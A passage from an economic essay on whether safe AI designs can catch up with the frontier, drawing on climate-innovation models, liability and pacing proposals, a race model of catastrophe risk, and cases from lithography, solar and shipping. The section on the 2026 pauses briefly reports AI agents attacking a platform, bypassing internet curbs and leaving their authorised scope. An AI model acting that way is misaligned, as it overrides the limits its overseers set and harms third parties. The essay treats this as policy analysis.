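Frontier companies might also concentrate on the customers who still needed them. As the capacity of 14-inch disk drives grew beyond what mainframes needed, it reached what large scientific computers and supercomputers required. AI companies that lost the work of processing invoices and meeting transcripts could similarly turn to security, trading and research, where customers will pay for any advantage over a rival. They would have less money, but more reason to spend it on capability.

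## The case for slowing the frontier or making it pay for its risks

Losing ordinary customers would probably delay frontier companies by only a few months. Governments could slow them much more by limiting how fast they develop new systems or by charging them for the risks those systems create. A safe design could then catch up without improving any faster than before. Economists have studied a similar problem in energy, where fossil fuels had a long head start over the alternatives.

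### Why research follows the leading technology

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can use two kinds of input, one clean and one dirty, such as renewable and fossil energy. In each period, every scientist chooses which technology to work on. A scientist who succeeds makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for that period. Scientists therefore compare the profits they can expect, and the ratio between them is

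$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d},$$

where $c$ and $d$ stand for clean and dirty, $\eta$ is the chance that a scientist succeeds, $p$ is the price of the input, $L$ is the number of workers in the sector, $A$ is the average quality of its machines and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to machines.

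The price term favours the backward technology, because its output is scarce and therefore expensive. The last two terms favour the advanced one, because it has a larger market for improved machines and better existing machines to build on. If buyers can easily switch between the inputs, those two terms outweigh the price term. All the scientists then work on dirty technology, and clean technology stops improving. This is a harsher version of the objection to cheap safe designs, because the incumbent's lead itself stops the challenger's progress.

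In the model, a large enough subsidy for clean research moves scientists from dirty technology to clean technology. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones stay the same. Once the clean machines are slightly better, research on them is profitable without the subsidy, and the government can end it. This works partly because the model has a fixed number of scientists, so everyone who moves to clean technology leaves dirty technology. Funding a safe AI design would not stop frontier companies from hiring and investing as before, so a government would need a separate way to slow them.

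Whether the subsidy can be temporary depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs when relative prices change. If machines account for a third of income, a temporary subsidy prevents an environmental disaster when the elasticity is at least 1.5, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. Between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after research has shifted to clean technology, so the government must intervene permanently. Below 1, the economy needs both inputs, and only an end to long-run growth prevents the disaster.

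The subsidy redirects future research but does little about pollution today, so Acemoglu and colleagues combine it with a carbon tax. A tax alone could both redirect research and cut pollution, but in one of their numerical examples it would have to start 40 times higher.

Delay lengthens the intervention because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. In the numerical examples, either technology improves by 2% a year when all the scientists work on it, so each year of waiting adds about a year to the subsidy. In one example, a ten-year delay does as much harm as an 8.5% cut in consumption in every period. Delay does more harm when the inputs are close substitutes, because the extra progress in dirty technology is worth little after the switch.

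Real inventors respond to prices in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (2023), a later review by three of the same economists and Lint Barrage, also presents evidence that firms' past innovations influence whether they later develop green or dirty technology.

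### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

No published work seems to apply this model to safe AI designs. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes Acemoglu's own proposals for redirecting AI with taxes and research subsidies, but he wants AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) does deal with safety, and models developers racing to build a new system. In that model, cheaper computing power makes systems less safe if the effort needed for safety rises steeply enough with performance.

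The account of why research concentrates on the leading technology fits AI well, because frontier models have the customers and each generation builds on the one before. But better chips and training methods can also help a safe AI design, whereas a better coal plant does not improve solar panels. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results hold with some spillover of this kind. In AI, the spillover may be large enough for a neglected safe design to keep improving, and much of the progress a subsidy paid for might have happened without it.

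They also consider a variant in which scientists either make existing machines more productive or make them pollute less. Subsidies for cleaner machines then have to be permanent, because the research improves the dirty technology without replacing it. A guardrail on a frontier model is more like a filter on a coal plant than a solar panel, so governments may have to fund guardrails for as long as people use frontier models.

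The damage in the climate model also differs because it builds up with the amount of dirty production, so a tax that reduces this production reduces the damage. But a single AI system that escapes its developers' control could cause a catastrophe however few jobs it had done, so a tax on each job would barely affect that risk.

### Charging for the risk

Liability law could make AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause, just as a carbon price makes the owner of a coal plant pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which firms that use an AI system bear the costs of its failures, so they will pay its developer more for a safer one. Audits and fines increase investment in safety without public money, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Slower adoption of its rivals would help a safe design.

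Licences go further, because a regulator can refuse one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that governments regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He had previously supported laws that mainly required transparency, but now wanted mandatory technical testing.

It matters whether the charge is a percentage or a fixed amount. Suppose again that a job costs $100 with the frontier design and $1,000 with the safe design, and that both costs fall tenfold a year. A percentage tax on the frontier design would have to stay at 900% to keep the prices equal. A fixed charge of $9 a job would be enough after two years, when the safe design costs $10 and the frontier design costs $1 before the charge.

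Fixed charges would therefore close the gap even if the frontier never slowed, but somebody has to decide that $9 is the right amount. Unlike the carbon in a tonne of coal, the chance that one job contributes to a catastrophe cannot be measured. Liability has a further weakness, since a company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. Liability should work better for deleted records and leaked data, which happen often enough to price. Current rules add far less than either charge in the example. By Alexander's estimate, they and the next round of demands together add about 2% to the cost of training a frontier model.

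### What a slowdown is worth

Suppose a safe design costs ten times as much as the frontier design and its cost falls tenfold a year. If a slowdown reduces the frontier's yearly fall from tenfold to fivefold, the parity formula gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 10 - \ln 5} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}.$$

The safe design starts one year behind the frontier, so it catches up once the slowdown has delayed the frontier's progress by a year. At the slower rate, that delay grows by about 0.3 years every year.

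| Frontier's yearly fall in cost | Years to parity from a ratio of 10 | Years to parity from a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Never | Never |
| Eightfold | 10 | 21 |
| Fivefold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Twofold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| None | 1 | 2 |

Slowing the frontier would also slow a safe design built on frontier models, because the design would have fewer improvements to draw on. If the design lost half as much progress as the frontier did, parity in the fivefold case would take 6.6 years instead of 3.3. If it lost 90% as much, parity would take 33 years, and if it lost just as much, the cost ratio would stay at ten.

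A slowdown would still help such a design, because the frontier would move less during each refit, leaving the design less far behind when the refit was finished. But it would not reduce the extra cost of the safe parts.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

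In August, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause, which the Press Trust of India covered in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

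After that decision, OpenAI's most capable system could be ahead of the most capable one it sold. A safe design competes for customers only with systems on sale. Suppose the design is a year behind the best existing model and companies hold each new model back for six months. It is then only six months behind the best model customers can buy. If costs fall tenfold a year, its cost ratio against that model is about 3.2 instead of ten.

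Holding back a model's release does not make the model safe, and its developer can still use it to build the next one. Holding back the release also delays any safe design built on that model, unless the design's developers get early access.

In September, Amodei proposed a wider slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between industry and governments, and international cooperation. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

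On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), revealing that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. If all frontier progress had stopped for those six weeks, an independent safe design could have reduced a tenfold cost ratio to about 7.7. The real effect was smaller because Google did not stop and Anthropic itself continued its smaller research projects, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

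Amodei also asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

Suppose a wait of 60 to 90 days were added to the six months a company normally takes to get from one model to the next, and the company made no progress during the wait. A tenfold yearly fall in costs would shrink to between 4.6-fold and 5.6-fold, and an independent safe design that began a year behind would catch up in three to four years. With a 14-day wait, catching up would take 14 years. In practice, the company could continue with its older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. But a fixed wait slows a company more as AI speeds up research. If the company needed only two months per model, a 60-day wait would halve its pace.

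According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing instead to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks there. Such a ceiling would help a challenger more than a speed limit would, because an independent safe design could catch up while frontier companies waited. Altman and Brockman did not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

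### Why one company's restraint achieves little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but reduces the company's chance of winning the market.

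Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard of a catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the companies' joint value would accept the delay if $V \ge r$, where $r$ is the monthly discount rate. A company in a race accepts it only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of companies, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner. The discount rate counts $N$ times because each company bears only its own share of the danger it adds. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 0.25% under the common rule and 8.3% in the race, and competition for the market accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference.

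| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals reduce theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement from binding all three companies.

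Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Even if audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, they would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

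These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set $\kappa$ so that racing companies would choose a 50% share. Gan therefore assumed much of the competitive pressure that the model describes. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and revenue from customers during the race. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but competition for the market explains less of the difference.

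Gan's model contains no safe design, but its version with a 12-month limit gives a rough idea of how much slowing the frontier could help. Under that limit, the frontier loses a year of progress, which is just enough for an independent safe design that began a year behind to catch up as the race ends.

### The case against slowing

Amodei wants a slower pace but opposes a full stop. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He considers a pause infeasible, and undesirable because it would also sacrifice great benefits. Even some supporters of restraint accept part of the argument about rivals. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint requires countries to verify each other's compliance.

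ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow down too, contrary to the usual assumption. It puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from. Limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. The estimates rely on scarce evidence about how much Chinese companies copy.

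If ChinaTalk is right, a slowdown holds back safe designs built on frontier models for the same reason it holds back Chinese companies. A government that wanted to help only the safe designs would have to give their developers, but not their rivals, access to unreleased models. A slowdown would make it easier for safe designs that don't depend on frontier models to catch up, but it would also help foreign rivals that don't depend on them.

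In a 2009 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to two countries and find that environmental regulation in the North alone may prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. The equivalent for AI would be a safe design good enough for foreign developers to choose it voluntarily.

Other opponents distrust the people who would write and enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competition. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, arguing that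 companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, and lose influence when the public is paying attention.

This worry applies to safe designs too. Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, but a safe design has to get near the frontier to compete. If its developer had to pay for the same tests and licences as much richer companies, the rules could widen the gap between safe designs and the frontier instead of narrowing it.

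Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company makes its money selling chips to AI developers, also rejects the call to slow down. Even companies that are willing to slow down might break antitrust law if they agree to do it together. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own racing encourages other companies to race, and that the safety standards it hopes to spread are still inadequate.

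While this argument continues, a slowdown becomes harder to enforce. Barnett reports estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a legal limit on training would have to keep falling. He considers both this progress and the release of a dangerous model that others can copy almost impossible to reverse. A government that waits may lose the ability to intervene in AI at all, whereas in the climate model waiting means it has to intervene for longer.

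## Whether trailing technologies have overtaken fast-improving rivals before

By the parity formula, a challenger that starts behind an improving incumbent can catch up only by improving faster. Engineers and investors have often backed such challengers anyway because they expected the incumbent to run out of room to improve, but in chipmaking they were wrong about this for decades.

### The limit that kept receding

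Chipmakers print circuits with light. A machine called an aligner projects the image of a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer lines make chips faster and cooler. From the 1970s, several companies tried to print finer lines by replacing the light with X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths.

These challengers could draw much finer lines than optical tools. Fabian Pease recalls that researchers used an electron beam to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later. The optical aligners of the late 1960s managed 10 to 15 microns, at least a thousand times coarser than that feature. But electron beams were slow, and SemiWiki, a trade site, explains that narrowing the beam to draw finer lines made them even slower.

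The challengers' backers were counting on a limit to what light could do. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how the industry calculated it. The smallest feature an aligner can print is

$$\text{resolution} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and $k_1$ is a constant that depends on the lens, the light-sensitive chemical and the quality of the process. In 1977, experts took $k_1$ to be 1 and thought that 0.24 microns was the shortest practical wavelength.

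They also thought lenses could not usefully get bigger, because a larger lens reduces the depth of focus, $0.5\lambda/NA^2$, which is the margin for error in the distance between lens and wafer. Chipmakers wanted this margin to be three times the resolution. Setting $0.5\lambda/NA^2$ equal to $3\lambda/NA$ gives an $NA$ of about 0.167, at which the finest possible line was 1.44 microns wide.

| Assumptions, with light of 0.24 microns | $NA$ | $k_1$ | Finest line |
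|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' view in 1977 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses, smaller margin for error | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| The same, with the best $k_1$ in research settings | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The formula was right, but the forecasters used numbers that described the equipment and factories of 1977. Nikon and Canon entered the industry and made better lenses than anyone had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to control their factories well enough to need a margin only as large as the resolution itself. Better chemicals and process control then lowered $k_1$. By 1994, experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns.

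Meanwhile, the challengers had to print ever finer lines to compete. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement for optical machines had to reach about 0.1 microns. This was especially hard because an X-ray mask had to be the same size as the finished circuit, whereas an optical mask could be five times larger. X-ray sources were also very expensive. IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography.

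Henderson reports that the industry's 1994 forecasts implied optical lithography would lose the most advanced work within three to four years, which didn't happen. According to Griff Resor, the industry expected in a later roadmap that optical lithography would end after the 0.13-micron generation, and listed four possible successors, but soon abandoned that forecast too. SemiWiki notes that X-ray lithography's backers had assumed optical machines would never get below 0.25 microns, but manufacturers later used them to make 14-nanometre chips.

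### Silicon as a moving target inside solar

Crystalline silicon panels were a challenger to coal but the incumbent within the solar industry. Thin-film panels replace the slices of silicon with a thin coating of another light-absorbing material. They need much less material but usually turn less of the sunlight into electricity. In 2008, a shortage drove the spot price of purified silicon above $400 a kilogram, and thin film looked like the cheaper technology.

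The Californian company Solyndra coated glass tubes with a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. In 2009 the American government guaranteed a $535 million loan for its new factory. But silicon producers had responded to the shortage by building more plants, and by late 2012 purified silicon cost less than $25 a kilogram. The price of silicon panels fell from about $4 a watt in 2008 to under $1 in 2012. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in September 2011.

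First Solar, which used cadmium telluride, did much better. By the end of 2008 it could make panels for less than $1 a watt, well below the price of silicon ones, but it later lost that cost advantage. The company survived, though thin film's share of the market fell from about a sixth in 2009 to around a twentieth a decade later.

Silicon panels became nearly 30% cheaper each year between 2008 and 2012, compared with the long-run trend of about 10% that Farmer and Lafond measured. Part of this drop came from the end of the shortage. Anyone who estimated silicon's progress from the years just before 2008, when prices had stalled, would have greatly overestimated how much time thin film had.

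### Why special-purpose computers arrived too late

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes a similar trap in computing. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so predictably that few companies saw a reason to design anything else, since anyone who wanted a faster computer could wait two years and buy one. Most companies that built unusual machines failed. Symbolics, which made computers for the programming language Lisp, went bankrupt in 1993. Thinking Machines, whose Connection Machine had up to 65,536 small processors working at once, went bankrupt in 1994.

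Suppose that general-purpose computers double in speed every 18 months, and that a company designs a special-purpose machine ten times faster than the best of them. If the machine takes three years to build, general-purpose computers will have doubled in speed twice by the time it goes on sale, so it will be only 2.5 times faster, and two years later they will have caught up. Even a hundredfold advantage would last only ten years from the start of the design.

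The calculation assumes the company builds its machine once. If it could redesign the machine every 18 months and use each new generation of chip manufacturing, it would stay ten times ahead. Thinking Machines and Symbolics updated their products, but they had few customers to share the cost of each new design, while the makers of general-purpose processors had millions.

Hooker argues more broadly that a research idea can win because it suits the existing hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for years because they need many simple calculations at once, while general-purpose processors were built to do a few complicated ones in sequence.

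### The shale gas boom

Incumbents can also improve suddenly. American drillers learned to extract gas from shale by fracturing the rock, and the benchmark price of natural gas fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous (2023) studied how such a boom affects clean energy in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*. In their model, cheap gas first reduces emissions by replacing coal, but it also makes clean research less profitable. Fewer people then do that research, and the switch to clean energy comes later or never happens. They found that renewable patents declined relative to fossil-fuel patents after the boom.

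Farmer and Lafond had earlier dismissed the fall in gas prices as tiny compared with that of solar panels, which became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. They thought cheap gas had such a large effect only because fossil fuels compete within a narrow range of prices. They also found that none of the more than one hundred minerals they examined had changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century.

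The comparison favors solar because it sets 57 years of solar progress against four years of gas prices. But over those same four years, panel prices fell about fourfold and gas prices about threefold, so solar still did slightly better. The fall in gas prices also overstates the setback to solar, because fuel is only part of the cost of electricity from gas.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the challenger will keep improving at the same rate. Farmer and Lafond project solar's past trend forward, whereas in the model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, the rate of improvement depends on how many people still find solar worth working on. So far, panel prices support Farmer and Lafond's approach, having fallen by about another two-thirds between 2013 and 2023. But manufacturers sell panels worldwide, and most of their customers did not have access to cheap American gas. A safe AI design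 has no such separate market, since frontier companies sell almost everywhere and recruit from the same pool of researchers.

### Challengers that caught a moving incumbent

One of the four successors on Resor's list, extreme ultraviolet lithography, did eventually succeed. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best older machines. Chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019. By then the older machines could print finer lines only by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, which made each further improvement more expensive.

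By Henderson's formula, the new machines could print lines only about 3.5 times finer in a single exposure. Their wavelength was about 14 times shorter, but their optics had a numerical aperture of 0.33 instead of 1.35. According to Pease's rule, a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. Measured by resolution, extreme ultraviolet was an exception, as were smaller disk drives and solid-state storage in their own markets.

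Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography succeeded largely because the companies that made and used the older machines backed it. ASML, which developed the EUV machines, was already the leading maker of the older kind. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy shares in ASML and put €1.38 billion into its research. Like the older machines, EUV machines use a mask four times larger than the printed image, which avoided one of the worst problems of X-ray lithography. Chipmakers still use the older machines for most layers of a chip.

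Graphics processors overtook general-purpose ones in a different way. Nvidia and its competitors designed them to draw images in video games, which, like training neural networks, requires many simple calculations at once. In 2012, researchers at Google used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores to train a large neural network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

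In terms of the parity formula, graphics processors shared most of the incumbent's progress because their makers could use the same advances in chip manufacturing. They also had an advantage that grew with each generation, since extra transistors could go directly into more parallel calculation. Gamers paid for this development before researchers needed it for neural networks. Thinking Machines had a similar idea about parallel calculation but no comparable group of customers to fund it.

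General-purpose processors were also improving more slowly by then. The performance of a single processor core grew by about 50% a year until the early 2000s, but by only about 20% a year in the decade after. General-purpose processors were still improving when graphics processors overtook them for this work, but they were easier to overtake than the ones Thinking Machines had faced.

Steamships took much longer to replace sailing ships. Builders began with ferries, tugs and river boats, which were never far from a supply of coal. Early engines burned so much coal that on long voyages the fuel left little room for cargo. *The Collier Problem* points out that sailing ships supplied the coaling stations because steamships could not do it economically. Steamships could replace sail on ocean routes only after engines became more efficient and there were coaling stations along the way.

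Scholars disagree about which of steam's advantages mattered most. *From Sail to Steam* (2025), which uses records of nearly 70,000 arrivals at Barcelona between 1795 and 1915, argues that speed was crucial. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, think shipowners cared more about carrying cargo cheaply and reliably than about speed. Sailing ships were also getting bigger and better, which some historians attribute to steam.

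### Whether a threat makes the incumbent improve faster

If they are right, the frontier's rate of improvement in the parity formula might depend on the challenger. A safe design that became a serious rival would provoke frontier companies to improve faster, which would partly offset its progress in catching up.

The idea of a "sailing ship effect" goes back to S. C. Gilfillan's 1935 history of ship technology, and W. H. Ward gave it that name in 1967. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, define it as deliberate improvement of an incumbent technology in response to a new competing one. The intention matters because sail might have improved at the same time as steam for unrelated reasons.

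Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, show how the effect could arise from ordinary profit-seeking. One firm sells the old technology and another the new, and customers divide between them according to performance. Each firm improves its product by spending on research:

$$P(t+1) = P(t) + \gamma R(t)\exp\left(-\frac{P_M}{P_M - P(t)}\right),$$

where $P$ is performance, $R$ is research spending, $\gamma$ is how efficiently the firm turns money into performance, and $P_M$ is the technology's physical limit. For a technology at the very beginning, each unit of spending buys $0.37\gamma$ of performance. Halfway to the limit it buys $0.14\gamma$, and at 90% of the limit almost nothing.

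The incumbent has no reason to spend on research until the new technology appears, and then it does so to protect its sales. In the standard case, the new technology still overtakes the incumbent, but later and at a higher level of performance. This outcome depends partly on the assumption that the new technology has the higher performance limit, which might not be true of a safe design.

The historical evidence is much more contested than the model. *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) re-examined two standard examples and found the effect in neither. One was sailing ships, and the other was the nineteenth-century alkali industry, in which the older Leblanc process competed with the cheaper Solvay process. Howells concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it happens at all. According to *The legend about sailing ship effects* (Sick,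 Nienaber and colleagues, 2016), he argued that investing more in a doomed technology would be irrational, and he doubted that the firms had meant to do so.

Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, went further, writing that the effect was "nowhere to be found" in the case that gave it its name. A later study by Damásio and Mendonça complicates this finding. They compared the average size of British sailing ships and steamships each year from 1865 to 1914. A standard statistical test found no link between the two. They then sorted each year's growth into five speeds, from very slow to very fast, and used a method that can detect less regular relationships. It showed that changes in sailing ship size followed changes in steamship size, and not the other way round.

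That is weaker support for the effect than it first appears. Fifty years of data provide fewer than 50 year-to-year changes, which the method divides among 25 possible combinations of speeds, or about two for each. Builders were also using new hull materials and framing methods for both kinds of ship. If steamship builders adopted these first, sailing ships would have grown later than steamships even if nobody was trying to compete with steam.

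De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, reply with a new statistical analysis of the roughly 60-year contest between sail and steam and conclude that the effect was real. De Liso has defended the idea since 2008, so the dispute is partly between long-standing supporters and sceptics. De Liso (2026), in *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly*, acknowledges that the idea still has only a niche audience.

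Cars are a more recent example. Sick and colleagues counted 62,422 patent families on car propulsion, each family being all the patents on one invention. California introduced rules to encourage zero-emission vehicles in 1990, and by the mid-1990s the share of patents on combustion engines had fallen from over 90% to about 60%. It then stayed between 60% and 70% until 2008, while the share on battery-electric cars dropped from nearly 40% to about 20%. Electric cars took the lead in patents in 2010.

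Sick and colleagues interpret the years from 1995 to 2008 as a temporary sailing-ship effect, but admit that they cannot easily separate it from the effects of regulation and fuel prices. This is a serious difficulty, because emissions rules gave carmakers a direct reason to improve their engines whether or not electric cars threatened them.

For AI, the dispute may matter less than it seems. In Filatrella and De Liso's model, the incumbent speeds up because it was previously a monopolist that did no research. Frontier AI companies already spend heavily to beat each other, so one more competitor would probably not speed them up much.

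### What incumbents take from their challengers

An incumbent can also respond by adopting the challenger's ideas. Electron beams failed to replace optical lithography, but they became the standard way to make its masks. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* describes mask makers switching from cameras to electron-beam systems because a new generation of optical machines needed more accurate masks. The accuracy of electron beams therefore extended the life of optical lithography. Speed mattered less in mask making, since one mask can print a great many chips.

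In the 1980s and 1990s, several of Intel's rivals sold processors that used simpler instructions and could run faster than Intel's. In 1995, Intel released the Pentium Pro, which translated its old, complicated instructions into simple ones inside the chip. Customers got much of the benefit of the new approach and could keep all their existing software, so they had little reason to switch.

An incumbent can keep or widen its lead by adding the useful part of a challenger's technology to its own, if that part can be separated from the rest. A frontier AI company could do this with a safe design. For example, if LawZero found a way of sorting data that made predictions more accurate, a frontier company could use the sorted data to train an agent with goals.

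But frontier companies might also adopt the part of the challenger's design that makes it safe, as they did with RLHF. The challenger's developers would then have achieved what they wanted, even though their design never won a market of its own. Intel's customers did not care whose ideas were in its chips, but with AI it matters a great deal which ideas frontier companies adopt. Their strongest commercial reason is to adopt the ones that add capability.

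### What decides how fast a new technology takes over

Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, argue that comparing two technologies directly is not enough to predict when one will replace the other. A new technology often depends on other things that do not exist yet, as steamships depended on coaling stations. An old technology can often gain from improvements in the things around it, as optical lithography gained from better chemicals and more skilful chipmakers. Together, these two conditions give four possible outcomes:

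| | Old technology has little left to gain | Old technology can still gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **New technology has what it needs** | Quick replacement | The two coexist for a long time |
| **New technology is waiting for something** | Nothing happens for years, then quick replacement | Slowest replacement |

Adner and Kapoor tested their predictions on ten transitions between generations of lithography equipment from 1972 to 2009, and the speeds of the transitions broadly matched. Projection scanners, for example, needed better lenses and more accurate masks. Once suppliers could provide them, the scanners became the dominant technology within four years of their launch, according to Semiconductor Digest. X-ray lithography was held up by a lack of masks and affordable X-ray sources, while optical machines kept getting better lenses. Ten transitions in one industry is a small sample,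 but it has the advantage that the customers and the product stayed much the same.

A guardrail for an existing AI agent probably belongs in the top row, since its developers can use existing models and computers. A separately trained Scientist AI belongs in the bottom row until LawZero has a working method for sorting its data and enough computing power to train at frontier scale. Its column depends on how much the frontier can still gain from better chips, data and software.

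Observers could misjudge a challenger in the lower left corner. It appears to be failing for years because everyone can see that nobody is buying it, while few people notice that the last missing part is nearly ready. Extreme ultraviolet lithography looked like this for much of its development. X-ray lithography looked the same from outside, but its missing parts never arrived in time.

### The challengers nobody remembers

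These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. People write histories of challengers that won or that publicly lost a lot of money. Solyndra became well known because of its government loan, while many other thin-film companies closed in the same years and attracted little attention. A challenger that never got beyond a laboratory usually leaves no sales figures.

The same problem affects larger datasets. Farmer and Lafond could study only technologies with several years of cost data, which exist only for products that sold for a while. Their 53 technologies therefore leave out most of those that failed early, so using them to estimate how often challengers catch up would give too high a figure.

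The record may also exaggerate how long incumbents last. Optical lithography was worth writing about because of the "unexpectedly long old age" in Henderson's subtitle, whereas a technology that disappeared on schedule would not have been surprising. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Henderson came closer than most to avoiding the first bias, because her data covered every commercial product development project in her industry from 1962 to 1986. Collecting that data for a single kind of machine took her two years of fieldwork and more than a hundred interviews.

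## Whether a safe design can improve faster than the AI frontier

The historical record of other technologies is too incomplete to show how often a challenger catches up with a fast-improving incumbent, but researchers have measured how fast frontier AI is improving and where its progress comes from. The developers of a safe design could share some of that progress and buy some of it, but they would have to match the rest with their own discoveries.

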